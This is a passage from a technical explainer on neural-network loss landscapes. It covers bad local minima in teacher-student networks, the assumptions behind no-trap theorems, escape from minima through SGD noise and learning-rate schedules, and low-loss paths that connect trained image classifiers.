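The slope at the end point is at most $\varepsilon$, the smallest curvature is $\lambda$, and $B$ limits how fast the curvature can change. When $\varepsilon$ is tiny and $\lambda$ is clearly positive, the $t^2$ term outweighs the other two on some small sphere around $w$. The loss is then higher everywhere on that sphere than at its centre, so a minimum must lie inside. A computer checked the bounds in exact arithmetic, which rules out rounding errors. The teacher's vectors do not have to be exactly perpendicular. Random vectors in high dimensions are nearly perpendicular, and nearly all teachers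 drawn that way produce the same traps.

In the trap for six units, five of the student's units each almost match one of the teacher's, with a weight of 0.99 on the right direction. Each also has a weight of 0.31 on the direction of the sixth teacher unit, so together they substitute for it. The student's sixth unit points partly away from that direction, with a weight of −0.60. To copy the teacher exactly, the student would have to rotate its sixth unit toward that direction and remove the 0.31 weights from the other five, but the first small steps of any such change raise the loss.

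This comes close to Gokhale's semantic barrier. If the student's output is the mean of a normal distribution with variance 1, half the squared gap is exactly the Kullback-Leibler divergence in his definition of fallibility. The loss averages this divergence over all possible inputs, though it weights them by probability. Training loss and fallibility are therefore almost the same quantity here, unlike in the example of the memorised sums. Each trapped student has divided the work wrongly, and its predictions must get worse before it can divide the work correctly. Safran and Shamir prove that this barrier is above zero but do not measure its height.

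These minima are bad only in the technical sense that a lower loss exists. With 20 units, the average loss in the traps was 0.033, which is about 99 percent lower than the loss of about 3.4 that a student would get by always giving the teacher's average output.

### Why high dimensions do not rule traps out

When a student network of 20 units was trained to copy a teacher of 20 units, 94 percent of the runs ended in a strict bad minimum. The student has 400 weights, so it is a good test of the popular argument that minima are rare in high dimensions, which Dauphin and colleagues drew on. If the sign of each curvature were an independent coin flip, a zero-gradient point would be a minimum with probability $2^{-400}$, or about $10^{-120}$.

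The coin flips are not independent. Move the weights a distance $t$ in some direction, and let $f$ be the network's output on one input and $y$ the right answer. The curvature of the loss on that input is

$$\frac{d^2}{dt^2}\,\frac12(f-y)^2=\Big(\frac{df}{dt}\Big)^2+(f-y)\,\frac{d^2f}{dt^2}$$

The first term is a square, so it is never negative. In the teacher-student loss, it adds exactly ½ to the curvature in every direction in which a single unit can move. Only the second term can make the loss curve downward, and it is proportional to the remaining error. As training reduces the error, the second term shrinks in all directions, so the curvatures tend to become positive together. This fits the observation by Dauphin and colleagues that zero-gradient points with lower loss have fewer downward directions.

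Even with truly independent directions, the argument would not show that training avoids bad minima. Suppose we add up 100 copies of the one-weight loss with two valleys from the first section, each with its own weight. Each copy has three zero-gradient points, two of which are minima, so the sum has $3^{100}$ zero-gradient points, of which $2^{100}$ are minima, or about one in 400 million billion. Gradient descent still ends in a minimum from almost every start, because it leaves saddle points and stays at minima. The proportion of minima among zero-gradient points is therefore a poor guide to where descent stops. Only one of the $2^{100}$ minima is the best, and if each weight is equally likely to start on either side of its peak, the chance of reaching it is less than one in $10^{30}$.

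The traps in networks with 20 units have a loss close to the lowest available, as one part of the theory of random functions predicts.

### How one more unit opens an exit

Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, explain why one extra unit makes such a difference. Like Ding and colleagues, they take a student network stuck in a bad minimum and split one of its units in two. The new units have weight vectors $\alpha w_i$ and $(1-\alpha)w_i$ for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. The split leaves the loss unchanged and the gradient at zero.

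If one half moves by a small vector $u$ and the other by $-u$, their effects on the output cancel to first order. The square in the curvature formula then vanishes, along with the ½ that kept the single unit at a minimum, and only the term with the remaining error is left. If that term is negative in some direction, moving the halves apart in that direction lowers the loss, so the minimum has become a saddle point, as it did when the one-weight example gained a second weight.

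Safran and colleagues prove that at least one unit can always be split in this way if the teacher's vectors are perpendicular and of length 1, the student has no more units than the teacher, and the lengths of the student's weight vectors add up to no more than $k$. They could not prove that every bad minimum meets the condition on lengths, so they tested it. For every width from 6 to 100, they ran gradient descent 500 times from ordinary random starts and 100 times from very large weights. Every minimum they found met the condition, and splitting any of its units would have produced a saddle point.

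The proof covers only minima that come from splitting a unit in a narrower student. A wider student can also have bad minima of its own, which explains why nearly half the runs with 19 teacher units and 20 student units still got stuck. The smallest example Safran and Shamir found has eight teacher units and nine student units. Seven of the student units each nearly match a different teacher unit, and the other two both point away from the eighth. Those two point in different directions, so they don't come from splitting one unit.

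Extra width makes a good fit easier to reach, but it doesn't make the loss bowl-shaped near a perfect fit. When the network is as wide as the teacher, the loss curves upward in every direction around each perfect copy of the teacher. With even one extra unit, there are points arbitrarily close to a perfect fit where the loss curves downward in some direction.

### Traps that remain at any width

Two recent results show that no amount of width removes every bad minimum. The first, *Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026), uses a teacher with two inputs and three units. The units point at angles of 0, 150 and 240 degrees, each with strength 1. The student can adjust the direction and strength of each unit. Its loss has a bad local minimum at every width from three upward. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof.

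With three student units, the trap is strict. The student's units point at about 320, 190 and 65 degrees, with strengths of 1.00, 1.39 and 0.60. The strong unit at 190 degrees lies between the teacher's units at 150 and 240 degrees and reproduces most of their combined output. The other two lie on either side of the teacher's unit at 0 degrees and together approximate its output. The loss is about 0.004, compared with about 0.25 for always predicting the teacher's average output. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that the loss is not zero by looking along a line of inputs on which the teacher's unit at 0 degrees produces a sharp bend. No student unit bends there, so the two networks cannot agree everywhere.

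Splitting the student's weakest unit in two does not let training escape this trap. The remaining error makes the loss curve upward when the halves separate, whereas separating them lowered the loss in the traps that Safran and colleagues examined. Merging the halves at their average angle never raises the loss, and it returns the student to the three-unit trap, where no nearby student has a lower loss. The same holds for any number of pieces, so the trap exists at every width. Extra units also add limited variety. With two inputs and positive output strengths, a student at any zero-gradient point has at most twice as many distinct directions as the teacher has units, however many units the student has. If a 1,000-unit student stopped at such a point while learning from this teacher, its units would point in at most six directions.

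When the student gets a fourth unit by splitting one of its units into two parallel pieces, the minimum is no longer strict, because a small shift of strength from one piece to the other leaves the loss the same. Shifting all the strength to one piece leaves the other idle, and the idle piece can then turn in any direction without changing the loss. If it turns towards a part of the teacher that the student underestimates and then grows, the loss falls. Arjevani, Bruna and colleagues (2025), in *Geometry and Optimization of Shallow Polynomial Networks*, use this construction to prove that any setting with two parallel units has such a path, and they note that it also works for the units discussed here. So the climb needed to reach a lower loss is positive at width three and zero from width four on, although a bad local minimum exists in both cases. Gradient descent would still not find the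 path by itself, because the gradient is zero along the level stretch.

A change of architecture removes the trap altogether. A linear skip connection sends the inputs straight to the output through one extra set of adjustable weights. It helps because the function that each unit applies has two parts:

$$\max(0,z)=\tfrac12|z|+\tfrac12z$$

Without a skip connection, the student has to match the teacher's $|z|$ parts and its linear parts with the same units, and an improvement in one can spoil the other. A skip connection can supply whatever linear part is missing, which leaves the units free to match the rest. Zimmermann and colleagues prove that every local minimum then has zero loss under these conditions:

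- Inputs come from a normal distribution, and the loss averages over all of them.
- Teacher and student have one hidden layer and a linear skip connection.
- The teacher's output strengths are positive, and its units' directions lie in a single plane.
- The student has at least as many units as the teacher, and none of its output strengths at the minimum is negative.

They expect the condition about the plane to be unnecessary. For a finite training set that resembles the normal distribution closely enough, they can rule out only bad minima that are the lowest point within a fixed distance. The effect of skip connections in deeper networks is still an open question.

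In the second result, Arjevani and colleagues study networks whose units raise a weighted sum of their inputs to a power. With squared units and a single input, the output is $\sum_i a_i(w_ix)^2$. Suppose the target is $x^2$ and every unit has $w_i=0$ and $a_i=-1$, so the output is zero. Any small change to the weights leaves all the $a_i$ negative, so the output either stays at zero or becomes negative, which is further from the target. This is a bad local minimum at any width.

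Training can arrive there from other starting points. If gradient descent takes infinitely small steps, the quantity $a_i^2-\tfrac12w_i^2$ never changes for any unit. For a unit that starts at $a=-1$ and $w=0.5$, it equals 0.875. To become positive, $a$ would have to pass through zero, where the quantity would be $-\tfrac12w^2$, which cannot equal 0.875. So $a$ stays negative. If all the units start this way, the output is never positive and training cannot reach the target.

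Such starts fill a region of positive volume, so a random start has a nonzero chance of landing there, but that chance falls quickly with width. When each $a_i$ is equally likely to start positive or negative, all of them start negative about once in 1,000 starts with ten units and less than once in $10^{30}$ with 100. There is also a flat path out of the trap, like the one for four units above. While $w_i$ is zero, $a_i$ can rise from −1 to 1 without affecting the output, and then $w_i$ can grow.

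### What the no-trap theorems assume

Other theorems rule bad minima out, and they do not contradict these examples, because each one assumes something that the examples lack.

The oldest results concern linear networks, whose units pass on their sums unchanged. Pierre Baldi and Kurt Hornik proved in 1989 that such a network with two layers has no bad local minima under squared error, and Kenji Kawaguchi later extended the proof to any depth and width. A linear network can only compute a linear function of its inputs, however many layers it has. All the traps described above depend on units that apply a nonlinear function, such as squaring, to their inputs.

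A second group of theorems covers networks that are very wide compared with the amount of training data. Many of these theorems show that gradient descent reaches zero training loss, but Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, points out that they typically require a width proportional to a high power of the number of examples. If the power were three, a network trained on 1,000 examples would need on the order of a billion units per layer. The weights of such a network barely change during training, and the network behaves almost like a linear model. The teacher-student losses average over infinitely many inputs, so no finite student is wide compared with the data.

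Some width theorems also prove less than their summaries suggest. Arjevani and colleagues restate a result that a wide enough network of power units has no "spurious valleys", meaning that from every setting of the weights, some path leads towards the lowest loss without the loss rising. For units that raise a weighted sum of ten inputs to the fourth power, 715 units are enough. Yet networks of that width still have the bad local minimum with negative output weights. It isn't in a spurious valley because a path of constant loss leads out of it. The theorem guarantees that the path barrier is zero, but gradient descent may still stop at that minimum.

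Wang covers much more realistic networks, including multilayer transformers. The units must apply a smooth function such as tanh or GELU, which excludes the dead unit above, and the network must meet a condition on its width. From almost every start, gradient descent with ordinary learning rates gets close to a zero-gradient point. Every zero-gradient point is a global minimum, except possibly those in a set of weight settings with zero volume.

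Wang's two statements make it unlikely that a random setting of the weights in a wide, smooth network is a bad stopping point. They don't show that training almost always reaches a global minimum, because gradient descent can reach a set of zero volume from many starts. In the one-weight example, the bad minimum is a single point, which has zero length, and gradient descent reaches it from every start between 0.08 and well beyond 0.96. The wide power networks are a closer comparison. All their bad minima lie in a set of zero volume, and descent still leads there from a region of positive volume. Ruling out bad minima as end points would also require showing that descent does not finish in the exceptional set, which neither statement implies by itself.

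### Hard problems without traps

Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) show in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that training could fail for practical purposes even if a network had no bad minima. They study tree tensor networks, in which each node combines the outputs of the nodes below it, and its own output is linear in each of them separately. Such a network can compute any logical formula that uses each input once, including parity, which is 1 if an odd number of the chosen input bits are 1, and 0 otherwise.

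Parity is a standard example of a function that is easy to compute and hard to learn. Any subset of the $n$ input bits could be the relevant one, so there are $2^n$ possible parities, and any two of them agree on exactly half of all inputs. A network that uses all but one of the relevant bits still does no better than guessing. The gradient, averaged over all inputs, therefore contains almost no information about which parity is correct. Michael Kearns proved that no method that relies only on such averages can learn every parity in a number of steps polynomial in $n$. This result applies to gradient descent on the full data with any network.

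Furman and colleagues prove that bad minima are not the reason, at least in these networks. A setting is minimum-norm if no other setting computes the same function with a smaller sum of squared weights. For every target that the network can represent, including parity, every minimum-norm local minimum has zero loss. If training in infinitely small steps starts at a minimum-norm setting, it visits only minimum-norm settings. From any other setting with positive loss, there is at least a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. The theorem about minima has been checked in Lean.

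Extremely flat saddle points can take the place of traps. For the parity of all $n$ bits, consider the setting in which every entry of every node is ½. It has zero gradient, and within a small distance $r$ of it the loss can fall by at most a constant times $r^{\,n/2+1}$. With 32 bits the power is 17, so a step of 0.1 can lower the loss by at most $10^{-17}$ times the constant. A way down exists, but the slope along it is so slight that training could take an enormous time to follow it. (Furman and colleagues prove the flatness of this one saddle and only conjecture that similar saddles explain why hard targets are hard in general.)

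Theorems about minima therefore cannot explain why training works so well in practice. A theorem that covers every target also covers parity, where training fails. The explanation has to involve something that ordinary tasks have and parity lacks, such as partial solutions that already predict better than chance. Kearns's worst-case result shows that gradient descent fails on some parities, but it does not show how often practical tasks resemble them.

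### Whether practical networks suffer

Bad minima are known to occur in networks of any width. Whether gradient descent ends in one depends on the size of the network and where training starts. In the cases above, the rate ranged from 94 percent to practically zero. The evidence is much weaker for networks in practical use.

Most of the evidence suggests that severe traps are rare. Practitioners usually reach a low training loss without much trouble, and their networks tend to have many more units than the task needs. Many also have skip connections, although these usually bypass a few layers at a time instead of linking the inputs directly to the output. But the small cases may also be easier than training on real data. For squared units, Arjevani and colleagues find that input distributions other than the normal generally produce exponentially more zero-gradient points, though not all of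 these are minima.

Mild traps would be hard to notice in a language model. Safran and Shamir knew that their student networks could reach zero loss, so a final loss of 0.033 showed that training had not reached the minimum. Nobody knows the lowest possible loss for a language model, because part of the loss comes from the unpredictability of text. A model that settled 1 percent above its lowest achievable loss would have an ordinary training curve.

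A direct check is also impractical for a large network. To prove that a point is a strict minimum, Safran and Shamir needed the curvature in every direction, which required a table of 160,000 numbers for a network with 400 weights. Each check took up to a few hours. For a model with a billion weights, the table would have $10^{18}$ entries. Researchers can estimate a large network's most extreme curvatures without the full table, but a strict minimum may have many curvatures only slightly above zero, which are hard to distinguish from zero or slightly negative ones using estimates.

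## Leaving a minimum by noise, large steps or restarts

Safran and Shamir trained their trapped networks with the exact gradient, so once the networks reached a strict minimum, they stayed there. In practice, training estimates the gradient from small batches, takes steps long enough to occasionally raise the loss, and often changes the learning rate. Any of these can move the weights out of a minimum, but escape can take extremely long and may not lead to a better solution.

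### Where the noise comes from

The random error in the gradient from a batch of $B$ examples has variance $\sigma^2/B$, where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the gradients of single examples differ. Each step multiplies the error by the learning rate $\eta$, which adds a variance of $\eta^2\sigma^2/B$ to the weights. A smaller learning rate also means more steps, in proportion to $1/\eta$, to move the same distance downhill. Over that distance the added variance is proportional to

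$$\frac{\eta^2\sigma^2}{B}\times\frac1\eta=\frac{\eta\,\sigma^2}{B}$$

The temperature $T$ is half of this, by a convention from physics. Doubling the learning rate therefore has about the same effect on the noise as halving the batch size. However, *On the different regimes of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) reports that above a critical batch size, temperature no longer governs how training behaves.

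### How long an escape takes

If the noise is equally strong everywhere and follows a normal distribution, the average wait in a one-weight valley is

$$\tau\approx\frac{2\pi}{\sqrt{h_{\min}\,|h_{\text{top}}|}}\;e^{\Delta L/T}$$

Here $\Delta L$ is the height of the barrier, $h_{\min}$ and $h_{\text{top}}$ are the curvatures at the minimum and at the top of the barrier, and $\tau$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. The exponential is the Arrhenius law that Gokhale used to describe hops between algorithms.

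In the one-weight example with two valleys, the climb out of the bad minimum is 0.717 and the constant in front is 1.2. The table shows the wait at several temperatures. Its last column compares the time spent in each valley over a run long enough to cross between them many times. This comparison uses a formula from *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017) that depends on the valleys' depth and width.

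| Temperature | Factor from the barrier | Steps to escape at a learning rate of 0.01 | Time in the better valley relative to the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36 | 4,300 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 1,300 | 160,000 | 360 |
| 0.05 | 1.7 million | 200 million | 140,000 |
| 0.02 | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 9 × 10¹² |

At a high temperature, a run escapes valleys quickly but is only slightly more likely to end up in the better one. Lowering the temperature would make the better valley much more likely, but escape becomes so slow that training ends before this can happen. This is the classic argument for starting with a high learning rate and lowering it later.

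Waits can be long in real training runs too. Linear networks that Ersoy and Wiesner started in a bad minimum took about 5,500 passes through the data to escape. Their test of the exponential law varied only the learning rate and fixed the batch size at 64, so it supports the claim about the ratio only for the learning rate, not for the batch size.

The law can also fail completely. In the earlier example with two training examples and a batch size of one, pushes of size 1 were too weak to ever carry the weight over the barrier. Yet at a learning rate of 0.1, where the temperature is 0.05, the law predicts an escape after about 20 million steps, because it assumes that arbitrarily large pushes occasionally happen.

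*The global convergence time of stochastic gradient descent in non-convex landscapes* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of the law for landscapes with many minima. For a small learning rate $\eta$, the average number of steps to reach the global minimum is roughly $e^{E/\eta}$, where $E$ depends on the landscape, the noise and the starting point. The proof assumes noise strong enough to make every transition possible, which excludes the example above.

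They illustrate this with three valleys in a row. The best valley is on the left, the run starts in the middle, and the valley on the right is deeper than the middle one. The climb from the floor of the right valley sets the average wait, not the climb out of the middle one, because some runs fall into the right valley first and take so long to return that they dominate the average. Simulations with 500 runs at each learning rate matched this prediction closely. If a landscape has no bad minima, $E$ is zero and the exponential wait disappears.

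An earlier paper from the same group, *What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (2024), shows that SGD with a constant learning rate never settles but concentrates near minima, some of which are exponentially more likely than others. This is reassuring only for runs long enough to reach that long-run distribution, and according to the 2025 result, that can take exponential time.

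### Real noise differs from uniform heat

The noise in SGD is weaker in some places and directions than in others. Mori, Ziyin and colleagues (2021), in *Power-law escape rate of SGD*, derive an approximation for its covariance $\Sigma$ near a minimum when the loss is squared error:

$$\Sigma(\theta)\approx\frac{2L(\theta)}{B}\,H$$

where $H$ is the Hessian at the minimum. The noise is strong in directions where the loss curves steeply and almost absent in flat ones. It also shrinks in proportion to the loss. The dead unit in the previous section, which random batches cannot move, is an extreme case of the first effect.

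Because of the second effect, the wait depends on the ratio between the loss at the top of the barrier and the loss at the minimum:

$$\text{escape rate}\;\propto\;\left(\frac{L_{\text{top}}}{L_{\min}}\right)^{-\left(\frac{B}{\eta h}+1-\frac n2\right)}$$

Here $h$ is the curvature at the minimum along the escape route and $n$ is the number of steeply curved directions. Suppose $B/(\eta h)$ is 10 and $n$ is 1, so the exponent is −10.5. A climb from a loss of 1.0 to 1.1 then multiplies the wait by 2.7. A climb from 0.01 to 0.11, which is just as high, multiplies it by about 86 billion. Uniform noise would give the same factor for both climbs. So SGD should leave very poor minima fairly easily and get stuck in mediocre ones, such as the traps Safran and Shamir found at a loss of 0.033.

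The uneven strength of the noise can also help. In one test from *A Walk with SGD* (2018), a network trained on the full gradient plus uniform noise got stuck. Neither lowering the learning rate nor removing the noise reduced its loss, but switching to ordinary SGD did. This is a single observation, but it fits the theory that noise helps a network leave narrow valleys more when it is stronger in the steep directions than when it is spread evenly over all directions.

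The time needed to leave a valley follows a different law again if gradients occasionally have very large errors. Developers often cap the size of each step, so leaving a wide valley takes several capped jumps in a row. The wait therefore depends on the valley's width and hardly at all on the barrier's height. *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape* (2025) shows that it grows as $\eta^{-(J(\alpha-1)+1)}$, where $J$ is the number of jumps needed and $\alpha$ describes how rare large errors are. With $\alpha=1.5$ and a learning rate of 0.001, the wait is on the order of 30,000 steps for one jump and 30 million for three.

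### Getting past saddle points

Escaping a saddle point is much easier than escaping a local minimum because there is no barrier to cross. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives the example $x_1^2-x_2^2$. With a learning rate of ¼, each step halves $x_1$ and multiplies $x_2$ by 1.5. Gradient descent needs about 34 steps to reach $x_2=1$ from $x_2=10^{-6}$, and about 68 from $10^{-12}$. The number of steps grows only logarithmically as the starting value of $x_2$ approaches zero.

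Earlier work had proved that if gradient descent converges from a random start, it almost surely doesn't end at a saddle like this one. Du and colleagues show that it can still take exponentially long to pass many saddles in a row. While the run is near the first saddle, descent keeps shrinking its displacement in the direction that will lead out of the second. It therefore arrives closer to the second saddle and stays there longer, and the delay keeps growing at each later saddle. If the first saddle takes 10 steps and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, 20 saddles take about 10 million steps.

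Adding a small random perturbation whenever the gradient becomes tiny solves the problem. It restores a displacement in every direction, so gradient descent spends about equally long near each saddle and passes 20 saddles in a few hundred steps. In the general proof, the number of steps grows only with a power of the logarithm of the number of weights. *Notes on Worst-case Inefficiency of Gradient Descent Even in R^2* (Zuo, 2020) shows that plain gradient descent can be exponentially slow with just two weights.

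These guarantees require a direction with clear downward curvature, but in real plateaus that curvature can be slight. *Marginals Before Conditionals* (2026) measured curvatures during one training plateau ranging from about −0.005 to about 2.8. Plain gradient descent is stable there only at learning rates below about 0.7, so its displacement along the downward-curving direction can grow by at most 0.36 percent per step, and growing tenfold takes at least 640 steps. After the plateau ended and training converged, the smallest curvature rose to about +0.0001, so the point of convergence was the first local minimum of the run.

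Noise helps much less at saddles with no downward curvature, like those Furman and colleagues found for parity. If the loss falls as $s^k$ with distance $s$ along the exit, the time to leave scales as $s_0^{-(k-2)}$, where $s_0$ is the starting displacement. For 32-bit parity, $k$ is at least 17, so a displacement of 0.1 makes this factor at least $10^{15}$.

### Steps too long for a sharp minimum

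Gradient descent can also leave a minimum without any noise. Near a minimum with curvature $h$, each step multiplies the displacement from the minimum by $1-\eta h$. If $\eta h$ is greater than 2, every step overshoots by more than the last, and the parameters move away from the minimum. A learning rate $\eta$ therefore makes every minimum with curvature above $2/\eta$ unstable, however low its loss.

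The example with two valleys shows that this can work against the better solution. The bad minimum has a curvature of 7.1 and the best one 8.9, so a learning rate of 0.25, which is unstable above a curvature of 8, destabilises only the best one. A run that starts near it ends up bouncing between about −1.16 and −0.83, inside the better valley but above its floor. Getting a run out of the bad valley takes a learning rate of about 0.45, and steps that large can also make the weights diverge.

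Real networks usually have flatter regions nearby, so an unstable run can drift into one. In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues observed that, when networks train on the full gradient, their largest curvature tends to rise to about $2/\eta$ and then hover there while the loss continues to fall. They called this the edge of stability. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (2024) attributes this to oscillations across the valley, which grow, carry the weights to a place with less curvature and then die down. On average, training behaves as if it followed the gradient but could not enter any region with curvature above $2/\eta$. *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives this description mathematically for valleys with very steep walls.

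So the learning rate partly determines which minima training can reach. But it selects them by sharpness, and a flatter minimum does not necessarily have a lower loss.

### Constant, then decaying: the river valley

Many language models now train with a warmup-stable-decay (WSD) schedule, in which the learning rate rises briefly, stays constant for most of the run and falls quickly at the end. The loss improves slowly during the constant phase and drops sharply during the decay. This drop is not an escape from a local minimum, although it can look like one.

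*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains why the loss drops when the learning rate is lowered, without assuming that the weights leave a local minimum. It models the loss as a steep valley with a river at the bottom that slopes gently downhill. At a high learning rate the weights bounce between the hillsides, which keeps the loss up, but they also travel quickly along the river. Lowering the learning rate reduces the bouncing, so the loss falls toward the height of the river at the point the weights have reached. For a straight river, Wen and colleagues prove that the distance travelled is close to the sum of the learning rates over all steps, and that the extra loss from bouncing is proportional to the current learning rate.

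For example, suppose the loss starts at 5. A high learning rate lowers the river part of the loss by 0.001 per step and adds 0.5 from bouncing. A rate ten times lower reduces the river part by 0.0001 per step and adds 0.05. After 400 steps, the loss is 5.10 at the high rate and 5.01 at the low rate. But if the high-rate run then drops to the low rate, its loss settles at about 4.65.

To look for the valley, Wen and colleagues trained a language model with 124 million weights and measured the loss along straight lines between saved copies of it. Between two copies saved while the learning rate was constant, the loss dipped in the middle, as it would if they were on opposite sides of a valley. Between copies from the start and end of the learning rate decay, the loss fell smoothly. The loss on each line never rose above its value at the higher end, so the path barrier between each pair is zero.

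They suggest that unpredictable words in the text produce the steep directions (the hillsides) and predictable words produce the gentle ones (the river). In a toy language where each city has its own mix of residents' names, the total curvature for a city at the best weights is $1-\sum_jP_j^2$, where $P_j$ is the share of residents with name $j$. The curvature is zero if everyone has the same name and 0.5 if there are two equally common names.

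Later tests mostly support the river-valley picture, but they also make it less specific to language. Belloni, Noci and Orvieto (2026), in *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, found the same dip and the same smooth fall in a language model with 160 million weights and in an image classifier with only 334,000. *Through the River* (2025) describes experiments in which removing the steep directions from each update did not harm learning. Wen and colleagues cite the reverse test, in which keeping only the steepest directions slowed training. Momentum adds part of the previous step to the next one. According to *Towards Understanding Momentum Acceleration in River-Valley Loss Landscape* (2026), it helps along a very flat, slowly turning river mainly by permitting a larger learning rate, and does not directly speed up travel.

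A rival explanation is that training behaves as if the loss were convex, with no bad minima and without a river valley. The WSD loss curve also closely matches a theoretical bound for convex losses, so its shape alone can't establish the river-valley account. Belloni and colleagues checked whether training looks convex along its path and found that, at nearly every point they sampled after warmup, the downhill direction pointed partly toward the run's final weights. Under both explanations, the loss can make its final drop without the run climbing over a barrier.

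Belloni and colleagues also found that the largest curvature rose during the decay. One would expect this from the stability limit, since a lower learning rate lets the weights enter steeper regions that were previously unstable. The decay therefore does more than settle the weights in a valley of fixed shape.

### Restarts and cycles

The simplest way to escape a bad minimum is to restart from new random weights. This works well if a fair share of starts succeed. With 20 units in teacher and student, 94 percent of Safran and Shamir's runs ended in a trap. If the other 6 percent reached zero loss, 50 independent starts would include at least one success 95 percent of the time. In the earlier sum of 100 two-valley losses, finding the best minimum would take more than $10^{30}$ starts. Restarting a large language model 50 times is too expensive.

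A warm restart raises the learning rate again but keeps the weights, and cyclic schedules do this repeatedly. The idea dates from 2017, but there is little evidence from language models that it leads to better minima. According to Wen and colleagues, several groups found that raising the learning rate after a cosine schedule (which lowers the rate gradually over the whole run) damages performance and that recovering takes considerable extra training. Belloni and colleagues mention sudden jumps in loss and forgetting.

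Wen and colleagues got better results with restarts after short decays. They trained models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights and decayed the learning rate at 50, 100 and 200 billion tokens, returning to the high constant rate each time. These models did about as well as separate runs with cosine schedules tuned for each length, and better than models trained with a repeated cosine cycle. Raising the rate again did not cause the drop in performance seen after cosine schedules. They suspect that a long stretch at low learning rates does hidden damage, but they do not identify it.

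In the river-valley account, these restarts are useful because they keep the progress made during each decay and resume fast travel along the same river. Comparing final losses can't rule out that a restart sometimes reaches a different valley. Matching a tuned uninterrupted run is useful for saving computation, but it is weak evidence that raising the learning rate helps a model leave a local minimum.

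### Whether language models reach a minimum

Language model training usually stops because the budget of text or computation runs out, and the loss would keep falling if training continued. Finding one direction in which the loss curves downward is enough to prove that the end point isn't a minimum, though proving that it is one would require checking the curvature in every direction.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for directions of downward curvature at over 3,000 checkpoints from more than 100 runs, with models of 43 to 787 million weights, and found them throughout pretraining. After warmup, the strongest downward curvature was at most about a tenth of the largest upward curvature. They used many batches to estimate downward curvature for the full loss, because an estimate from a single batch tends to exaggerate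 it. Lowering the learning rate could take a run well away from the edge of stability, but downward curvature remained common under every schedule they tried.

These runs apparently never reached a local minimum, so it would be wrong to describe them as stuck in a bad one. The largest current models are far bigger than the ones tested, but they would have to behave very differently for this conclusion to change.

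The downward directions may matter little over short stretches of training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of a model with 150 million weights and replaced the loss around each one with a simple bowl that leaves out downward curvature. For checkpoints late in training, training on the bowl predicted the real fall in loss to within 10 percent for most of the next tenth of the run. For checkpoints from the first half, the prediction failed within about 2 percent of the run. A nearly finished model, though not at a minimum, therefore behaves much like one descending into a bowl.

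None of this shows that the valley is a good one. A run can be far from any minimum and still be in a valley whose floor has a higher loss than the floor of another valley, with a high barrier between the two. Curvature at the end point describes the loss only near that point, so it can't be used to tell whether a lower valley exists elsewhere.

### What noise cannot do

Noise cannot move training across high barriers in a realistic time. At a temperature of 0.02, crossing even the small barrier in the two-valley example would take $4\times10^{17}$ steps. Raising the temperature shortens this time but also keeps the loss higher and weakens the gradient's influence, which is why Furman and colleagues call noise an inefficient and indirect way out of a bad minimum.

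Noise also does not favour a better solution if the training loss is no lower there. On the untilted ring, where the loss is zero everywhere and the valley is equally wide throughout, uniform noise would move the weights at random, and they would spend equal time at every point. If the valley varies in width, noise tends to push the weights toward the wider parts. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, observed this in image classifiers even where the loss rose slightly, and the same push can hold a run in place. The wider parts may or may not give better answers on new data.

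The network that memorised 30 sums is a harder case. Its training loss is zero, and if it was trained with squared error, the gradient of every example is also zero, so no batch changes the weights. There is then no gradient noise, and neither a higher learning rate nor a smaller batch will create any. True addition would be a far better algorithm, but the weights will not change unless something other than the training loss acts on them, such as a penalty on their size.

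## Image classifiers joined by low-loss paths that training does not follow

Noise cannot carry training over a high barrier in a realistic time, so it matters whether high barriers separate the solutions that training finds. Along straight lines, they clearly do. Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, blended the weights of pairs of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. One design, VGG-16, normally misclassifies about 7 percent of new photographs. Halfway between two trained VGG-16 networks, the error reached 90 percent, the same as random guessing. Between networks with skip connections, the error peaked at 80 percent for one design and 66 percent for another.

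In 2018, Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues independently searched for curved paths between trained classifiers, and both groups reported paths along which the loss hardly rises.

### Bending a chain of networks

The chain that Draxler and colleagues bend toward lower loss comes from a method that chemists use to find the easiest route between two arrangements of a molecule. The two trained networks at its ends stay fixed while the search moves the networks between them:

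1. Place a few intermediate networks at equal distances along the straight line.
2. Compute the loss gradient at each one and discard the part that points along the chain. Move the network downhill using what remains.
3. Space the networks out again along the chain, and repeat steps 2 and 3 one or two thousand times.
4. Measure the loss at nine points between each pair of neighbours. Where it is well above what the neighbours' own losses suggest, insert another network.
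5. Run 14 such cycles, lowering the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.001 along the way.

Step 2 has to discard part of the gradient because otherwise the intermediate networks near the top of a barrier would slide into the valleys at either end, and the chain would no longer sample the highest part of the route.

The untilted ring from the first section is a simple test case. The straight line from (1, 0) to (−1, 0) has a peak loss of 1 at the centre. An intermediate network that starts near the centre, slightly to one side of the line, moves sideways to the ring at about (0, 1). The chain now has two straight pieces, each with a peak loss of 0.25. Adding a network in the middle of each piece and letting it move out to the ring gives four pieces with peak losses of about 0.02.

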